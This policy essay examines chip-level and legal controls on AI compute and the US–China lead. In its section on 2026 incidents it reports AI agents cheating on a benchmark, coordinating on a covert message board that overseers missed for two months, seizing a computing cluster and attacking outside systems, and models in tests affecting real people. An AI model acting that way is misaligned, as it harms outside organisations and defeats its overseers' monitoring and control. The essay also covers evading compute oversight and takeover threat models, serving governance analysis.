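The traffic between sites might also reveal the run. Twenty data centres that exchange similar amounts of data at regular intervals are probably being used together. But the developer could vary the timing or add meaningless traffic, and Ansari reports that this is likely to hide the pattern. Investigators might learn more from the developer's staff, since engineers would have to keep the 20 sites synchronised and repair the run when a site failed.

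Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The objection is persuasive against a plan to find every large training run in the world, but less so when the regulator only wants to know what a handful of named companies are doing with the chips they own or rent.

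### Training in another country

A developer might also move the forbidden run to a country with weaker rules. It could rent a foreign data centre that already has enough chips, which is much quicker than building one. Foreign cloud providers might ignore an American regulator's request for records, and American inspectors would have no right to enter the data centre.

Governed chips would have an advantage abroad because the control mechanism is built into them. If a chip in Abu Dhabi needed a signed licence from an American regulator, a run on it could not continue without one, whatever the local rules were. But the host country would have to accept that arrangement, and ungoverned chips would be as useful to the developer there as at home.

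Congress can also regulate what American companies do abroad, and the EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers trained them. To escape both, a developer would have to move its headquarters and give up customers in two of its largest markets. A developer that only wanted to train a model for internal use could more easily evade these laws for a while.

A move would show up in the developer's accounts as large payments to a foreign landlord or cloud provider. Chips on their way to a new site would appear in shipping records, and Ansari cites research that uses customs data to find hidden supply routes. Staff would travel, and terabytes of data and weights would have to cross the border.

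Location checks could reveal whether the developer had moved its own chips. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a trusted server within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of that server. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The regulator would need servers near every declared site and would have to investigate each chip that repeatedly answered too late. These checks don't cover foreign chips that the developer rents under another name.

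### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to an existing mandate, but it would not apply to chips that stay in the United States. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers advanced chips when they are exported, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover an Nvidia chip that goes straight to a data centre in Texas and stays there.

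The Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Periodic audits of the buyer's premises would count. Rehman objects that owners can hide things before a scheduled visit. The audits would have to be random or at very short notice to be worth much, as would audits to detect tampering.

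Stronger mechanisms would take longer. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess them. It could then choose whether to require them, and would have up to two more years to do so. The May 2025 version allowed one year for the assessment and obliged the department to act on the result. If the March version became law in December 2026, basic measures would be due in December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

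The bill may well become law soon as part of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported this plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senator to agree and first backed the bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days and could differ from the March version.

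The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that tracking may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with Representative Foster's account of Nvidia, one of its members. According to Newsroom America, Foster recalls that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The company evidently considers tracking practical for customers who cooperate. It imposed the requirement by contract, without waiting for new hardware or a new law. Nvidia could set a similar condition for data centres in the United States, but it has no commercial reason to do so.

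The most careful assessment of feasibility is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that the government could verify chip locations at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". This would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention. Ansari cites a much more optimistic estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. But the system also needs someone to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, and inspectors to follow up the leads.

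CSET's preferred design combines timed signals from the chips with physical inspections. It would let companies try different methods at first, and make a single organisation responsible for a registry of where every chip belongs, even after several resales. A third party certified by Commerce would run the servers, so that chip companies would not be checking themselves. A domestic regime could use the same registry and independent operator, with the developers' American sites added.

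Foster wants to go further with a bill, planned for early 2027, that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. If it covered chips in American data centres, it would come much closer to what domestic enforcement needs. If Congress passed it by mid-2027 and chipmakers needed only the 18 months in CNAS's best case, the first chips built to comply would be ready around the end of 2028. Any accelerator sold before then would remain ungoverned unless it received a firmware update.

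## Which risks fall while Chinese chips stay outside

Western chip-level controls can reduce only risks that start with Western developers or depend on their chips. The set of such risks depends on who has the most capable models. We assume for now that Western companies do, and that nearly every chip they can use has a working mechanism.

### Six risks while the West leads

| Risk | Function that does most of the work | Effect with China outside |
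|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during training or internal use | Licensing, as a way to halt | Some reduction, if someone notices the danger in time |
| Misuse of Western models | Weight protection | Lower until a comparable Chinese model is available |
| Accidents from haste among Western rivals | Reporting, plus licensing if rivals accept a limit | Potentially much lower |
| Concentration of power in one company | Reporting | Slightly lower; licensing could raise it |
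| Theft of weights | Weight protection | Much lower for most thieves |
| Harm from Chinese or openly released models | None directly | Almost unchanged |

A developer has lost control of a model when the model acts against the developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Once someone notices the danger, a regulator could halt the model by withholding the chips' operating licences. This doesn't depend on China, and it works even if the model has broken into other companies' computers, as long as its weights are still in the developer's data centre. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Few hijacked computers could run a frontier model, so the agents would still need the developer's chips. Halting those chips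 would stop the agents, although any ordinary malicious programs they had planted would keep running.

A training licence can let the regulator act earlier, by refusing to approve a run until the developer has shown that its test environment is sealed off from the internet. Inspectors would check this, and the chips would stop only a developer that went ahead without approval.

Misuse depends on what a user wants, which a chip can't detect. Developers limit it by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users ask, and closing suspicious accounts. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without the filters. Protecting the weights therefore reduces misuse by making people use the developer's service. A government can then restrict access by ordering the company to do so, which requires no chip functions. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding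 the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department did this in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models.

The protection lasts until criminals can download a Chinese model that is equally useful to them. Defenders can use that time to prepare. A few months is enough to fix many software flaws but probably not to build defences against an engineered virus. In a report on automating AI research, IFP worries about fields like biology, where defences may take longer to deploy than new methods of attack.

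Western rules could greatly reduce the risk that developers rush. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks has a reason to cut its safety tests short. Signed compute reports could ease each company's suspicion that its rivals were breaking the rules, and licences could hold them all to an agreed limit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An American developer's closest rival is therefore usually another American developer, so rules that leave out China can still remove the most immediate reason to hurry.

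Concentration of power is harder to address. IFP warns that a company that automates its own research could use far more capable models internally than it sells to the public, which might give it great advantages in business, hacking or persuasion. A regulator could see from compute reports that a company was devoting a growing share of its chips to internal work, but not what the company was gaining from it. Licences could cap the company's compute, but they would give a great deal of power to whoever held the signing keys. A rule that delayed releases while internal work continued would worsen the problem by widening the gap between what the company and everyone else could use. Chinese models outside the regime may even reduce this risk by giving customers an alternative to a dominant American supplier.

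Protecting model weights makes them harder for every type of thief to steal. Preventing theft also preserves the Western lead, which several of the other benefits depend on.

Controls built into Western chips don't reach models that Chinese developers train and run on Chinese chips. China has its own AI regulations, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed. They require developers to register and test their models, a system that Carnegie says has not dramatically slowed innovation. Western regulators have no way to check how well this system controls the dangers that worry them. Once a model's weights are free to download, neither Chinese nor Western governments can recall them. Western rules can reduce the risk from Chinese models only indirectly, by making Western models harder to copy and by giving defenders more time.

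### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed that Western developers can cause serious trouble without China's involvement. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes the worst of these, in which AI agents broke out of OpenAI's systems in July and attacked several outside ones, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI was testing the agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, which they couldn't fully solve without cheating. Since May, agents had been using a store of software packages as an unauthorised message board. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran in July, 1,196 found the board, and more than 700 of those used it to discuss cheating. Within four hours they had worked out how to cheat on the whole benchmark.

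The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Leech and Fraser say OpenAI repeatedly failed to detect the activity over two months, although it took place on the company's own infrastructure and in something close to English. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

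Anthropic's models also entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

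Compute reports would not have prevented any of this. The tests were a normal use of the chips, and 43 runs of a hacking exercise use negligible compute compared with a training run. The evidence was in what the models wrote, which a count of operations would not show. To look for further cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged.

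Operating licences would not have stopped the tests either, because the chips would have had valid licences. A regulator could have halted OpenAI's agents if it had known about them, but OpenAI itself didn't know for weeks. In the British case, the organisation running the test was part of a government that might hold the power to order such a halt.

Encrypting the weights would have made little difference, since the agents could attack outside systems without copying themselves. A limit on outgoing data would probably not have stopped them either, because hacking commands are tiny compared with the weights.

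IFP says OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's computing clusters before attacking outside services. Chip-level controls might have helped. The agents might have found the cluster harder to use if its machines had received their decryption keys only after attesting that they were running an approved program. But research software often lets agents run their own code, so they might have done the same things inside an approved program. The takeover also strengthens the case for a halt switch in secured hardware, though someone would still need to notice the problem.

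Simpler measures would have done more than chip-level controls to prevent the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic needed a working barrier between its tests and the internet, and OpenAI needed someone to read the message board. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its incidents to weak operational security and two problems with how its models behaved. Researchers who studied the OpenAI case told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A statute could require sealed test environments and independent monitoring before a developer tests a dangerous model. Western companies would then cause fewer such incidents, whatever Chinese companies did.

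### How far behind Chinese developers are

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is the upper end of the lead, so the lead may at times be shorter. His range is wide, and he runs a company that campaigns for tighter export controls.

Reports differ on how the gap has moved. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing it through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The essay *America First*, written after the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, put Chinese models only months behind. By the end of November, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that American companies had made distillation much harder and that Chinese developers were starting to fall behind again, though this is only one reader's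 impression.

The lead could grow if AI speeds up research more in the West than in China. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind today, and Western developers double their speed while Chinese developers do not. In six months, Western developers would make what used to be twelve months' progress. Chinese developers would reach the same point 8 + 12 = 20 months from today, 14 months after Western developers. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress suggests that such a doubling may have begun at that company. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. A Chinese developer that learns from American models would also share in some of the gain.

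Giving the gap as a single number of months also leaves out differences between capabilities. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead in AI refers to, how large the lead has to be and how long it has to last. For example, a Chinese model might trail Western models by ten months in biology but only two in hacking. A rule about dangerous hacking capabilities would then have much less time to work than the average gap suggests.

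### What a delay does to the lead

Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind, and a licensing rule delays Western developers by three. Without the rule, Western developers would reach a new capability in month 0 and Chinese developers in month 8. With the rule, Western developers reach it in month 3. Nobody has the capability for the first three months, only companies subject to the rule have it for the next five, and after month 8 companies outside the rule have it too.

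The calculation changes if Chinese progress depends partly on Western progress. Call the original gap *L*, the Western delay *d*, and the share of that delay that also slows Chinese developers *s*. The time during which the capability exists only under the rule is then

*L* − *d* × (1 − *s*)

as long as the result is above zero. With *L* = 8 and *d* = 3, this gives five months if Chinese developers work independently (*s* = 0) and eight if every Western delay holds them up equally (*s* = 1). The table adds theft and a smaller gap.

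| Case | West reaches the capability | China reaches it | Time it exists only under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 0 | Month 8 | None |
| Chinese developers work independently | Month 3 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| Half the delay also slows them | Month 3 | Month 9.5 | 6.5 months |
| All of it slows them | Month 3 | Month 11 | 8 months |
| Spies steal the weights a month after training | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month |
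| Chinese developers were only two months behind | Month 3 | Month 2 | None |

*America First* argues that Chinese AI progress may depend almost fully on American models. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying public American models, slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, based mostly on "a few interesting tweets", and that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use. The truth is probably somewhere between independence and full dependence, so a regulator should not count on the eight months.

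Chinese developers can copy only the Western models they can access, so a rule that delayed public releases would delay copying even if Western companies kept improving their internal models. This would preserve the Western lead better than delaying training. But it would not reduce the risk of losing control of a model during training or internal use, and it would widen the gap between the tools companies use internally and those available to the public.

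Theft can undo most of the benefit of a delay. In the example, successful spying cuts that benefit from five months to one. A government should therefore require developers to protect their model weights strongly before it makes them wait. Otherwise, it may gain little from the delay while giving a foreign intelligence service more time to prepare the theft.

Delays also add up. If the rule adds three months to each of three successive generations of models, Western developers end up nine months behind where they would have been. An independent Chinese developer that started eight months behind would then be a month ahead. The regulator could avoid this by ending the delay after one generation, or by using it only for a capability that justified giving up that much of the lead.

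### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is one Western developer that has shown restraint in practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and voluntary steps towards them. The company has delayed pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from existing data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The decision did not follow an incident. Amodei says the main purpose is to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

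The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can improve its methods and apply them when the run begins. Competitors also keep working. If another American company were a few weeks behind Anthropic, the delay would mostly change which of them reached those capabilities first.

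A training licence that only delayed the start of large runs might therefore achieve much less than the length of the delay suggests. The two or three days also don't account for how Anthropic uses the time. If the company used the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, it could preserve months of the Western lead.

Lifland is more hopeful about "waiting periods", during which a developer may not use a new model to build better ones. Amodei proposes starting with 60–90 days and has committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two milestones. All the estimates assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Those for the longer rule also assume that it starts in January 2027 and requires a wait for every small improvement.

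| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The longer waiting period would leave 1–2.5 months of the lead at the white-collar milestone if independent Chinese developers were six months behind, and 7–8.5 months if they were twelve months behind. The rule could therefore leave an acceptable lead or nearly use it up, depending on which end of Amodei's range is right.

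Chips are not well suited to enforcing a waiting period, because they can't distinguish a model designing its successor from one helping a customer with similar code. Evaluators inside the company could find out by asking staff and checking job logs. Lifland would rather cap the compute that developers use for AI research, and governed chips could supply part of the evidence of compliance.

Outsiders also have to decide whether to believe a company that says it is holding back. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders could check this with signed records of each job, or through the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with, who can ask the engineers what they had planned.

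### The objection that restraint helps China

Opponents of one-sided rules argue that they slow only the companies that obey them. If the delay lasts longer than the West's lead, they say, the most capable models will belong to developers whom Western governments can't inspect or halt, and the West will have lost influence without making the world safer. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's plan. Amodei shares part of the worry. In Part 2 he rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei replies that the West has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act. ChinAI's *Anthropic's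 Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the idea that the contest must be decided within a couple of years, and Bauschard doubts that a small advantage in models would bring military domination. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for domestic rules alone, because making AI safe would take many years. He proposes pausing, seeking an international deal, and resuming as slowly as possible if China refuses.

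The objection is convincing against long or repeated delays. It is weak against compute reports, which take developers very little time, and it doesn't apply to weight protection, which makes it harder for China to catch up. Short delays are harder to judge. They are easiest to defend when the danger is an accident inside a Western company, since nobody in the West benefits if that accident happens sooner.

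### Groundwork for an agreement with China

Domestic controls might also make a later agreement with China easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a possible path. Governments would first require their own developers to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and accept audits of their data centres. Allied countries would then agree on common standards, and an international agency would check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if the agency had found that those countries met the standards. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. China could regain access to the chips if it later accepted the same checks.

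That incentive is weaker than it was when Belfield wrote the paper in 2024. He thought a Chinese supply chain able to replace Western chips was years if not decades away. Chinese buyers have since turned increasingly to domestic chips, so each year access to Western ones gives China less reason to negotiate. Negotiations would have to depend more on each side's wish to know that the other was not secretly racing ahead.

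Practical trials can help rivals reach that point. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974, the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but disputes over verification had delayed its ratification. The treaty took effect in 1990.

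IFP wants the United States to begin similar work on AI. It recommends that CAISI and industry jointly run a consortium to build test hardware, hold prize competitions and coordinate construction of a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends that American officials discuss verification in existing AI talks with China. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable ways to enforce rules would make countries more willing to cooperate. They add that letting regulators monitor what chips are doing might reduce the need to keep the chips out of rival countries, but only if the monitoring was extremely reliable.

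However, a treaty needs stronger hardware than domestic rules do. Tamper-evident chips may be enough against a company that has to admit inspectors, but China and the United States could each use their intelligence services and chip factories to defeat a mechanism. Ansari finds that the functions most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. A successful trial with cooperative American companies would show that the system worked in daily use, but it would be little evidence that the system could withstand a state. China would also have reason to distrust chips that Nvidia designed and an American agency could switch off, and the United States would distrust Huawei's.

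Inspectors could make up for some of the hardware's weakness. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could already verify an agreement by combining company records with on-site inspectors who question employees. If so, the most useful parts of domestic enforcement to carry over would be chip registries, inspection routines and ways of checking a training run without exposing its secrets. None of these requires China to trust an American signing key, but China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and getting used to such visits takes time. The IAEA, for example, adopted its model agreement on inspections more than a decade after its founding.

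Governments that want their domestic trials to support a treaty could publish the chip designs, let allied inspectors take part, and ask their own intelligence agencies to try to defeat the mechanism. If NSA specialists could make a chip undercount its operations without leaving a trace, negotiators would know not to rely on that chip in China, even if it was good enough for enforcing rules in the United States.
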